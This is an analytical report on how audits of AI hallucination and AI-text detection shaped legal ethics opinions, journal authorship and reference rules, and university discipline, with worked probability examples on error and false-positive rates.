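When the results were first released in May 2024, Thomson Reuters objected that the team had tested the wrong product for general legal research. The team had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's practice guides. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool, but it now granted access, and the team ran the same questions between 23 and 27 May. In the revised manuscript of June, the Westlaw tool did worse than Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests had found about 90% accuracy on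 the kinds of question customers ask. LexisNexis said it had promised linked citations free of hallucinations, not perfection. That defence works only if a link to a real case counts as success even when the case doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

The objection that the questions were not typical is stronger. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult ones, and they wrote that their figure was not an estimate of how often the tools fail in ordinary use. They were testing the vendors' claim that RAG had solved the problem, and hard questions are a fair test of that claim. LexisNexis also released a new version of its tool after the test, and later tests cover newer products.

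### What Formal Opinion 512 took from the audit

The American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on 29 July 2024. It covers competence, confidentiality, candour towards courts, supervision of staff and reasonable fees. In footnote 14 the committee cited the June manuscript by Magesh and colleagues, a preprint that did not appear in a journal until April 2025.

This earns the grade "cited" and is one of the clearest links between an audit and professional guidance in any field. The effect of the citation is less clear. The committee used the study to support its warning about hallucinations, which it could have illustrated with *Mata* alone. The study's distinctive finding was that tools built for lawyers also fail, so a reader might expect strict advice on those tools.

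The advice is rather relaxed. The committee wrote that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. In the committee's example, a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts tests the tool on some of them, finds the summaries accurate, and may not need to check the rest by hand.

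Early reactions were favourable, and Muchman (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, called the opinion thoughtful. The sharpest criticism came almost two years later, in National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026). It describes a lawyer who has used a legal research tool for some time, has never seen it invent a case, and therefore checks less. The opinion seems to allow this, although the committee had cited evidence that such tools hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. The committee had also called the technology "a rapidly moving target", so experience with earlier versions is a poor guide to the current one.

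The best reply to the critics is that they have read one sentence without the rest of the opinion. In its discussion of candour, the committee tells lawyers to review AI output, including citations and analysis, before submitting it to a court, and to correct any errors. A lawyer who files an unchecked citation would breach that duty whatever the earlier sentence allows. The word "less" is also a comparison, and Magesh and colleagues did find fewer hallucinations in the legal tools than in GPT-4. Light checking is also reasonable for a list of ideas, because a bad idea does little harm until somebody relies on it.

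That reply works for court filings but not for advice to clients, which no judge or opposing lawyer will check. Legal tools also make errors that are harder to spot, so each answer may need a closer reading even if fewer are wrong. The critics are right that the committee should have excluded legal research from its sentence about reduced checking.

Their concern about the contracts is also reasonable, because a lawyer who checks 20 summaries and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%. Dozens of summaries in a set of 500 could still be wrong. The committee did not say how large a test should be.

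In its Ethics Opinion 267, the Mississippi Bar repeated word for word the sentence about reduced checking, which was the weakest part of the original opinion, and added the advice to "trust but verify".

### What a 17% error rate means for ten queries

Suppose a lawyer puts ten questions to a tool that hallucinates in 17% of its answers, and that each error is independent of the others. The chance that one answer is clean is 0.83, so the chance that all ten are clean is 0.83 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 16%. The chance of at least one hallucination is the rest:

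1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

At a 33% error rate, the worst in the study, a lawyer who asks ten questions has a 98% chance of getting at least one error. Past experience with a tool can also mislead. A lawyer who tries a tool with a 17% error rate on five questions has a 39% chance of seeing no errors, even if they check every answer perfectly.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A lawyer working on one case asks related questions, so if the tool misinterprets the central statute, most of its answers may be wrong, and otherwise they may all be right. In the extreme case where ten answers are either all wrong or all right, the chance of at least one error is only 17%. For related questions, the chance would normally be between that and the 84% for independent errors.

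The 17% rate may not apply to a lawyer's ordinary questions either, because the test questions were harder than average. If the tool hallucinated in 5% of answers to ordinary questions, the chance of at least one hallucination in ten independent answers would be 40%. The test also had only 202 questions, so a result of 17% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 12% to 23% on questions of the same kind. The calculation therefore can't be used to predict how many mistakes a law firm will see in a given month, but it is still a good reason to check everything that matters, since even a 40% chance is far too high for a court filing.

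### What bars and courts have done since

Several state bodies acted before the ABA. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* lists California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania. California published its guidance in November 2023, before either of the large audits, and Florida issued its opinion in January 2024, the month Dahl's first version came out. That April, New York's bar association told lawyers to understand the benefits and risks of the tools they use. Magesh and colleagues pointed out that lawyers could hardly do so when no vendor had published error rates. New York had referred its members to general reading about AI, which contains little information about any particular product.

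Some courts have since stopped treating AI as a special case. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, allows lawyers to use AI and does not require them to disclose it in their filings, but holds them responsible for the final product. Other courts have increased the penalties. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, and wrote that fines and public embarrassment were not deterring people. Their firm had already warned its lawyers about AI and had a policy on its use.

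A California case from May 2025, *Lacey v. State Farm*, bears directly on the dispute over Opinion 512. Lawyers from two firms had used Google's Gemini and two legal products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. About nine of the 27 citations in their brief were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The special master, a private lawyer appointed by the court to handle part of the case, ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. The lawyers had not checked the citations even though they had the legal products available. Nobody established which tool had produced which error, so the case doesn't show that the legal products invented anything.

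The best-known count of such incidents is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The total passed 700 in December 2025, and about nine in ten of those decisions dated from that year. It passed 1,000 in early 2026. In May 2026 National Law Review described the list of sanctioned lawyers and litigants as still growing.

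Invented citations continued after *Mata*, the standing orders and the ethics opinions, but these numbers do not show that the guidance had no effect. Far more people now use AI to write legal documents, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fakes, so the count could rise even if each user had become more careful. More than half of the entries involve people without a lawyer, whom bar opinions do not address and who may never have heard of a judge's standing order. The count also excludes every false citation that nobody noticed, and probably most of the subtler errors that Magesh and colleagues found, because a wrong description of a real case attracts less attention than a case that does not exist.

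A better test would compare the number of invented citations per thousand filings in similar courts with and without certification orders. The orders began at different times in different courtrooms, so researchers could also compare the same judge's cases before and after an order. Without such a comparison, they can't tell from the count whether Starr's certificate works better than the Fifth Circuit's decision to rely on its existing rules.

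## Invented references and journal rules

Chatbots invented journal articles as well as court cases. Journal editors wrote their first rules on chatbots in January 2023, mostly in response to a few papers that named ChatGPT as an author. This was four months before *Mata* reached the national news and more than seven months before the main audit of invented references. Stokel-Walker (2023) covered the dispute over authorship for *Nature*'s news pages in *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*. The American Medical Association's *AI in Scholarly Publishing* (2024) lists two preprints and two articles, one of which gave an email address for the chatbot.

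### The first six rules

The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) was first to publish recommendations, on 20 January 2023, in *Chatbots, ChatGPT, and Scholarly Manuscripts* (Zielinski, Winker and colleagues, 2023). *Nature* followed on 24 January, *Science* on 26 January and *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, on 31 January. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals on misconduct, issued a position statement on 13 February. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added guidance on AI to them in May, according to EMWA's *ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)* (2023).

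All six decided that a chatbot cannot be an author. They differed more on disclosure and on what evidence they mentioned.

| Rule, 2023 | Disclosure | Responsibility | Tests mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAME, 20 January | Tool, version and queries | Authors, including for accuracy and full citations | A preprint's figure on references; a news report on generated abstracts |
| *Nature*, 24 January | In the methods or acknowledgements | Only people can be accountable | Generated abstracts, with no source |
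| *Science*, 26 January | None, because AI text is banned | Authors | An unnamed study of abstracts |
| *JAMA*, 31 January | In the acknowledgements or methods | Authors, for the integrity of AI content | None in the rule |
| COPE, 13 February | Which tool and how authors used it | Authors, fully | None |
| ICMJE, May | In the cover letter and manuscript | Authors | None in the AI section |

The editors argued mainly that an author must be able to answer for the work. Nature reasoned that authorship carries accountability and that AI tools "cannot take such responsibility". COPE added that a chatbot can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright, and Zielinski and colleagues pointed out that nobody can sue or punish one. These objections would apply even to a chatbot that never made a mistake, because it still couldn't explain its data to a suspicious reader.

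Journals also print papers by people who died before publication, but those authors took responsibility for their part while they were alive, and their co-authors can usually vouch for it. Kaebnick and other bioethics editors describe accountability as the usual argument against AI authorship, and they themselves stress that AI lacks moral responsibility.

*Science* went further than the others. *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (Thorp, 2023) banned all AI-generated text and images and made any breach scientific misconduct. Thorp argued that authors already certified their work as original, and that text from ChatGPT was plagiarised from ChatGPT.

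That March, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) criticised publishers for a "knee jerk reaction" to a handful of chatbot bylines. This is a fair criticism of the authorship rule, since few researchers wanted to share a byline with a chatbot, but less so of the rules on disclosure and responsibility, which cover any use of one in writing a paper.

### Whether reviewers could spot a generated abstract

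The audit best known to editors in January 2023 was still a preprint. Gao, Howard and colleagues posted it in December 2022 and published it in April 2023 as *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts with detectors and blinded human reviewers*. They gave ChatGPT only the title and journal name of each of 50 abstracts from five leading medical journals and asked it to write its own version. Reviewers then judged a mix of real and generated abstracts without knowing which were which.

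The reviewers recognised 68% of the generated abstracts and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. The reviewers knew that some were fake, so an unsuspecting editor would probably miss more. Abstracts are also easy to fake because they contain no full methods or data to examine. ChatGPT made up all the results, often with a believable number of patients. Gao and colleagues recommended that authors disclose their use of such tools and that journals add detection software to their checks.

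Three of the January texts drew on this work or seem to have. Zielinski and colleagues cited it through a *Nature* news item when they warned that peer review might not catch generated text. *Nature*'s editorial mentioned, without citing a source, that scientists had found such abstracts hard to spot. Thorp wrote that reviewers in "a recent study" had caught only 63% of the fakes. He probably meant Gao's study and got the number slightly wrong, but because he named no source, the strict grade for his text is "matched without citation".

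The finding did not support his ban well, because a journal cannot reliably enforce a rule against generated text if reviewers who are already suspicious miss a third of generated abstracts. *Science* dropped the ban in November 2023 and allowed AI-assisted writing if authors disclosed it.

### How Walters and Wilder checked 636 references

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) measured how often ChatGPT invents references. They had both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a short literature review on each of 42 topics from many fields. The 84 reviews contained 636 references, and they searched several databases and websites for every cited work.

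A reference counted as invented if the work it cited did not exist. If the work existed but the reference had a substantive error, such as a wrong author, date or page number, it counted as real but wrong. Formatting errors did not count as substantive. 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors.

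For GPT-3.5, 45% of the references were real and 57% of those had no substantive errors, so about 26% of all its references were usable as they stood (0.45 × 0.57). For GPT-4, the figure was about 62% (0.82 × 0.76). Invented references and errors in real ones mean different things to an editor, because a careful author can misprint a page number but has no innocent way of citing an article that doesn't exist. Even a correct reference may not support the sentence it is attached to, and checking that the work exists does not reveal this.

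*Scientific Reports* published the audit on 7 September 2023, after all six rules. It cannot have influenced any of them.

### What changed in the medical editors' text

The influence of audits is easiest to trace in WAME's guidance, because both versions have reference lists. In January, Zielinski and colleagues quoted a drug discovery preprint which reported that "just 6%" of the references in text drafted with ChatGPT were correct. They concluded from this that authors and editors must make sure references are complete and correct, exactly as for text written by people. The preprint barely qualifies as an audit, since it describes one writing exercise, but WAME used it to justify this requirement.

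The 31 May revision of *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* (Zielinski, Winker and colleagues, 2023) cited neither the preprint nor the news report on abstracts. Its 13 references include an encyclopaedia, news articles, technical reviews and ICMJE's recommendations, but no audit of a chatbot. At least one audit had been published by 19 May, eight days before Zielinski and colleagues consulted their online sources. In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) found that 47% of 115 references were invented and another 46% were real but inaccurate.

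The duties nevertheless became stricter. Authors now had to state what they had done to "ensure the accuracy of all their references", and had to check that cited sources supported the chatbot's statements. The editors attributed the revision to the spread of chatbots and to "emerging concerns regarding lack of authenticity". The January version had cited a test as part of its case for the duty on references, but the May version dropped that citation, so anyone who read only the May version would grade the duty "matched without citation".

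The revision also had a rule for studies that, like the audits, used a chatbot to generate results. Researchers were to report the full prompt, the chatbot's version, and the time and date of the query. Most of the health-advice studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed gave no date, though many of the papers were probably finished before the end of May.

### Invented references in print

The 2023 audits measured what chatbots produced. Researchers have since searched published papers for invented references that authors, reviewers and editors missed. The largest such study in medicine, a letter by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference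 rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

Topaz's team checked only references with a digital identifier, about 97 million of 126 million, so their count excludes invented references without one. They also did not attribute every fake to chatbots, because paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent papers) and deliberate manipulation could account for some. But the steep rise in fakes after 2023 makes chatbots the most likely main cause.

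Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, far more than Topaz found in a similar number of papers. Yin's team included preprints and fields outside medicine and estimated the total, whereas Topaz counted individual cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, but both show a sharp increase.

AI conferences have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) identified nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference from three language-technology conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 invented references in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Those papers were about 1% of all accepted papers, and three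 to five experts had reviewed each one.

Researchers also differ on which faulty references count as invented. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 as wholly fabricated and 27 as partly corrupted. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), on computing education, counts a reference as hallucinated if its title and venue are real but all its authors are false. Under that definition, a manual check of 464 candidates confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. Walters and Wilder might well have called a reference with false authors a real work with an error.

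Automated counts of rare faults can be badly wrong. If a program wrongly flagged one genuine reference in a thousand, a search of 97 million would produce 97,000 false alarms, more than twenty times the number of fakes Topaz's team reported. The team told 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026) that avoiding such errors had been their main technical difficulty, and that human reviewers had put the system's accuracy at 91%. An earlier version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a phantom citation rate of 17% in 50 survey papers on LLMs, but the rate fell to about 0.14% when the references were read from the papers' source files.

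### Disclosure and penalties

Few authors disclose that they used AI. MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) covers two studies of journal submissions. Authors disclosed AI use in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts sent to *JAMA* and its sister journals between August 2023 and October 2025, and in 5.7% of more than 25,000 sent to BMJ journals in 2024. At the *JAMA* journals, the rate rose from 1.7% to 6.0% over the period. The researchers thought authors were under-reporting, since surveys find much wider use of AI.

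Authors may have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. At the *JAMA* journals, disclosure was more common in manuscripts that editors rejected, or authors withdrew, before review. An author who saw the figures could easily conclude that editors penalised honesty. The figures don't prove this, because weaker papers may rely more on AI.

Journals have begun to retract papers over invented references. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes three cases between December 2025 and July 2026. In the latest, *PNAS* withdrew a commentary on the ageing brain in which most of the dozen or so references could not be found. Its authors had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn article identification numbers into formatted references and had not checked the output. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), *The Lancet*'s deputy editor, Sabine Kleinert, said the journal rejects papers with inappropriate hallucinated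 references, even if it has already accepted them.

The preprint server arXiv announced a harsher penalty on 14 May 2026. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check AI output, such as an invented reference, every listed author faces a one-year ban. After the ban, according to Economist Writing Every Day, a reputable outlet must accept their papers before arXiv will take them. Integrity specialists quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the policy but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

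In August 2026 the *JAMA* journals banned authors from using AI to generate or format references, or to draft opinion pieces and letters. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) attributes the ban to the growing number of submissions with invented citations that editors had seen.

Enforcement is uneven. At the time of the *Lancet* letter, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes a November 2025 paper that cites a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to one of the website's founders. The journal had still not updated the paper a year later. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis is investigating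 an editorial on academic freedom, written by two of its journal editors, that contains several fake references.

### Responsibility or an error rate

Suppose that in September 2023 a journal had used Walters and Wilder's results to set a rule allowing references from any model that invented fewer than one in five. GPT-4, which invented 18%, would have passed, but a paper with 30 of its references would have contained about five fakes. The journal would also have had to test each model, and authors would have had to know which version they were using.

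Such a limit would be nearly useless today because the newest models would pass easily. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports that Stanford researchers found these models almost never invent references. Yet invented references in print increased between 2023 and early 2026. Their number depends on how often models err, how many people use AI and how many check its output, and some authors use older or weaker tools.

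The rules based on responsibility have needed much less revision. The remark in *Nature*'s January 2023 editorial that LLMs could not yet cite their sources soon became outdated, but the editorial's argument about accountability still holds. WAME dropped its 6% figure in the May revision but kept the recommendation. ICMJE's current *Use of AI by Authors* still makes people responsible for everything they submit, and adds that hiding AI use may count as misconduct.

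However, a rule can last without working well. Authors were already responsible for their references when fake ones began to multiply, and arXiv's code of conduct held every author responsible for the whole paper before the server added its ban. Audits of published papers can help editors enforce such rules by showing them where to look and how many false alarms to expect. *JAMA*'s ban on AI-generated references is closer to a rule based on an error rate, and it may seem unnecessary if the tools stop inventing references. In the meantime, the ban adds little work for authors, because ordinary reference managers can do the formatting.

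## AI-text detectors and student discipline

Journals mostly ask authors to disclose their use of AI, but many schools and universities turned to software meant to recognise AI-written text, and some teachers punished students because of its scores. These detectors are separate products from chatbots, and their errors harm different people, since they can make an honest student look like a cheat. The most fully documented case of a test leading to decisions by universities and public bodies began with a March 2023 audit of seven detectors.

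### Seven detectors and 91 essays

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and, for comparison, 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14 years old. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT cannot have written them. The detectors included GPTZero, Originality.ai and a tool that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its older model GPT-2.

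The false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly labels as AI-written, averaged 61.22% for the TOEFL essays and 5.19% for the American ones. Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023), which covered the journal version that July, gives the TOEFL figure as 61.3%.

A second detector would have given these writers little protection. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 essays. If their mistakes had been independent, at an average rate of 61%, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most. In all, 89 essays (97.8%) were flagged by at least one detector. The publisher's press release, which Scimex carried, seems to have misread this figure, since it describes a single detector that flagged nearly 98%.

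The two groups of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. The Americans were younger and wrote on other topics, and the essays from a test-preparation forum may contain memorised phrases. The samples were also small, as Liang and colleagues acknowledged, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. The gap of 56 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison alone cannot show how much of it came from writing in a second language.

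### Why predictable wording looks like AI

Many detectors of the time relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. A language model assigns each word a probability, given the words before it. For a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A text has a perplexity of 10 if a language model gives every word a one-in-ten chance. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text has low perplexity. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which also lowers perplexity, so a detector that relies on this measure can't tell their writing from a chatbot's.

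Several of the audit's results fit this explanation. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. The team also examined 1,574 papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference, all submitted before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after the team adjusted for review scores.

The best evidence came from rewording the same essays. When the team asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell from 61.22% to 11.77%, even though the essays now contained AI-written wording. The team also had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, and the share that the detectors flagged rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. This second result is weaker evidence, because a detector that flags an essay ChatGPT has just rewritten is arguably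 right.

Detectors caught up to 100% of 31 college application essays written by ChatGPT, but at most 13% after Liang and colleagues told ChatGPT to "elevate" the essays with literary language. A student who cheated with a little care could therefore avoid being flagged more easily than an honest student with a limited vocabulary. Liang and colleagues strongly cautioned against using detectors in education, especially on work by non-native English speakers.

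### How accurate detectors were in general

In a broader test that spring, a European-led team with members in six countries ran 54 documents through 14 detection tools (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca et al., 2023, *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*). The team used nine documents of each of six kinds: human-written English, human-written text machine-translated into English, two sets of unedited ChatGPT text, ChatGPT text edited by hand, and ChatGPT text paraphrased by another program.

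No tool reached 80% accuracy. When only clear and correct verdicts counted, accuracy ranged from 33% to 76%, and Turnitin's detector scored highest. The tools missed about a fifth of the unedited ChatGPT texts, about half of the manually edited ones and 71% of the paraphrased ones. Overall, they were more likely to miss AI text than to flag human writing as AI-generated.

False accusations made up 2.4% of verdicts on the documents written in English and 11.1% of verdicts on the translated ones. GPTZero did worst, wrongly flagging nine of the 18 human-written documents. Turnitin flagged none, but with so few documents its true rate on similar texts could still have been as high as 15%. The team had also accepted Turnitin's offer of a login, so the company knew the documents were part of a test.

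These figures are much milder than Liang's, although at least six of the nine writers worked in countries where English is not the main language. But they were academics, and their documents were far longer than a TOEFL essay. The contrast suggests that the bias depends on fluency and text length, and that "non-native" is too broad a label for the people at risk.

Weber-Wulff and colleagues concluded that universities should not use the detectors they had tested. They wrote that a detector's score might prompt a conversation with a student but could not be the only basis for an accusation.

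### Turnitin's reply

Turnitin's detector was an obvious concern because many universities already used the company's plagiarism checker, but Liang's team had not tested it. Adamson, a machine learning scientist at Turnitin, replied for the company in *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*. He objected that all 91 TOEFL essays in Liang's study had fewer than 150 words, while Turnitin's detector required at least 300.

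He then tested Turnitin's detector on essays from public collections, with up to 2,000 texts in each of four groups: short texts (150 to 300 words) by native writers, short texts by non-native writers, and longer texts by each. For the longer texts, the false positive rates for native and non-native writers were both slightly above the company's 1% target, and the difference between them was small and not statistically significant. For the short texts, both rates were well above 1% and the gap was larger.

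The reply is good evidence that Liang's 61% figure does not apply to Turnitin's detector on longer essays, since a gap that large would have been obvious. It is weaker evidence that the detector has no bias. With 2,000 essays in each group and rates near 1%, the test would usually miss a difference of half a percentage point, which could mean that non-native writers faced about 50% more false flags. Most of the non-native essays were also closer to secondary-school work than to university papers, and the company was testing its own product. On short texts, Adamson's results support Liang's finding.

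Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS, the organisation that runs TOEFL, later trained purpose-built detectors on essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The detectors recognised ChatGPT's essays with close to 100% accuracy, and the team found no bias against non-native writers. Bias is therefore avoidable, at least under exam conditions. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026), also from ETS, explains that detection is easier in exams because the questions are fixed, candidates write under supervision, and the developer has thousands of genuine answers to train on. Hao calls accurate detection in open settings an unresolved challenge, and ordinary coursework is such a setting.

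### Vanderbilt's decision

Universities learned of the audit mainly through news reports. On 15 May, while the study was still a preprint, Stanford's AI institute published a news item, *AI-Detectors Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Stanford HAI, 2023). In it, James Zou, the study's senior author, advised schools to avoid relying on detectors, especially if they had many non-native English speakers. In August, Najarro's *Another AI Issue for Schools to Know About* (2023) passed the warning on to American schoolteachers.

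On 16 August 2023 Vanderbilt University in Tennessee announced that it was disabling Turnitin's detector. In its explanation, which has a reference list, the university said that detectors are more likely to flag non-native English speakers, citing the Stanford news item. The grade is therefore "cited second-hand". Vanderbilt's staff consulted the item on 18 July, eight days after the journal had published the study itself.

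Vanderbilt gave several other reasons. Turnitin had switched the detector on with less than 24 hours' notice, at first offered no way to turn it off, and had not explained in any detail how it worked. Newspapers had reported false accusations at other universities, and OpenAI had just withdrawn its own detector. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and it calculated that the company's claimed false positive rate of 1% would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.

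That calculation rests on Turnitin's own figure and doesn't depend on the audit. The audit raised a concern about who the 750 students might be, but it had not tested the product Vanderbilt was switching off. Vanderbilt could well have made the same decision without the audit.

### What a false positive rate means for honest students

The share of flagged students who are innocent depends on the false positive rate and on how many students cheat. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, AI wrote 100 of the essays, and a detector catches 80 of those. The other 900 students are honest.

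| False positive rate | Honest students flagged | AI-written essays flagged | Share of flagged students who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Turnitin's target) | 9 | 80 | 10% |
| 5% (about Liang's rate for the American essays) | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 61% (Liang's rate for the TOEFL essays) | 549 | 80 | 87% |

If a detector's false positive rate is 1%, a flag is fairly strong evidence, though one flagged student in ten is innocent. If the rate is 20%, a teacher who punished every flagged student would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

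When few students cheat, even a good detector is unreliable evidence. If ten of 1,000 essays are AI-written, a detector that catches eight of them and has a 1% false positive rate would also flag about ten honest students.

An overall false-positive rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 20% of one group of 100 students and 1% of the other 800 among the 900 honest students. It would flag 20 students from the small group and eight from the large one, for an overall rate of only about 3%. A university that looked only at the overall rate would not notice that most of the wrongly flagged students came from the small group.

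### Civil rights guidance in the United States

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, published a brief on the issue in December 2023. The brief concerned pupils still learning English, whom federal civil rights law protects.

The first example in *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights in November 2024, describes the same problem. In the example, a high school teacher runs a class's book reports through a free online detector that has a low error rate for native English speakers and a high one for everyone else. It flags the only two English learners in the class, neither of whom used AI. The teacher fails them and reports them for dishonesty, and the principal trusts the detector's result over the students' word. The office wrote that it would probably have reason to investigate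 a complaint based on these facts.

The office named no study in the example, so the grade is "matched without citation". But this match is much stronger evidence of influence than a general warning that chatbots make mistakes. Liang's team had reported the same combination of a low error rate for native speakers and a high one for non-native speakers, and OpenAI's warnings about ChatGPT contain nothing like it. The office may have learned of it from the brief, a news report or the study.

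The guidance never had the force of law, and the department has since rescinded it. It contained 21 examples on subjects including facial recognition and basketball schedules, so its withdrawal doesn't show that officials changed their minds about detectors. Title VI, the civil rights statute behind the first example, still applies. Parents can still file complaints under it, but they can no longer cite current guidance that describes their child's situation.

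### The ombudsman's cases in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's complaints process can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. In July 2025 it published summaries of four cases about alleged AI use. Aformeziem writes in *Catching the wrong students* that three involved international or second-language students, and that the ombudsman upheld three complaints at least in part.

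In one case, a student told a misconduct panel that, as a second-language writer, they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel recorded this as an admission of paraphrasing with AI. The ombudsman partly upheld the complaint, finding, among other things, that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

This finding concerns Liang's question at a single university. Aformeziem does not mention the ombudsman naming any study, so the finding is also best graded "matched without citation". The ombudsman did not have to decide whether Turnitin's detector was biased, because the university's mistake was failing to ask whether it was. The university could have looked at the company's analysis, checked that the essay was long enough, and concluded that the score deserved some weight.

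In a second case, the ombudsman upheld an international student's complaint in full because of procedural failings. The university did not show the student the evidence before the hearing, and it gave no reasons for dismissing the student's explanation about the writing aid Grammarly. The ombudsman would presumably have upheld the complaint even if the detector had been perfect.

In another case, a university penalised an autistic student and later cleared them. The same software had already flagged an earlier piece of the student's work, which the university had also found to be human-written. The case shows a danger in treating repeated flags as confirmation. A student's style stays much the same from one essay to the next, so whatever triggered the first flag may well trigger the second. The chance of two false flags in a row may therefore be much higher than the 1 in 10,000 expected if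 each were an independent accident with a probability of 1%.

There is still only limited evidence that AI-text detectors falsely flag autistic writers more often than others. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. They could not confirm who was autistic or be sure that people had written all the posts. Universities also mostly use newer detectors.

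### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The leading commercial detectors now do far better on published writing than the tools of early 2023 did on essays. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) on 1,992 human-written passages, including news articles, novels, résumés and reviews. All three had false positive rates of 1% or less on medium and long passages and below 3% on short reviews.

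These are best-case figures, because the researchers set each detector's cut-off score after seeing which scores best separated the human and AI texts. A university can't do that, since it doesn't know which essays students wrote themselves. The researchers also tried a stricter method that a university could adapt, in which they set a maximum false positive rate and then adjusted each detector to stay below it. Only Pangram could meet a limit of 0.5% and still catch nearly all the AI text.

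Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026, at their default settings. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages of about 500 words as AI, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly all AI text written from a simple request. When a model was given five passages by an author and imitated their style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of its text, and about a quarter or more of the scientific passages.

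In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 free and open-source detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, using texts from before 2023 to measure false positives. The false positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. When the researchers tested versions of the same manuscripts revised by professional editors, the rate was higher for some detectors and lower for others. One detector's rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. The company that edited the manuscripts supplied the data and employs one of the researchers.

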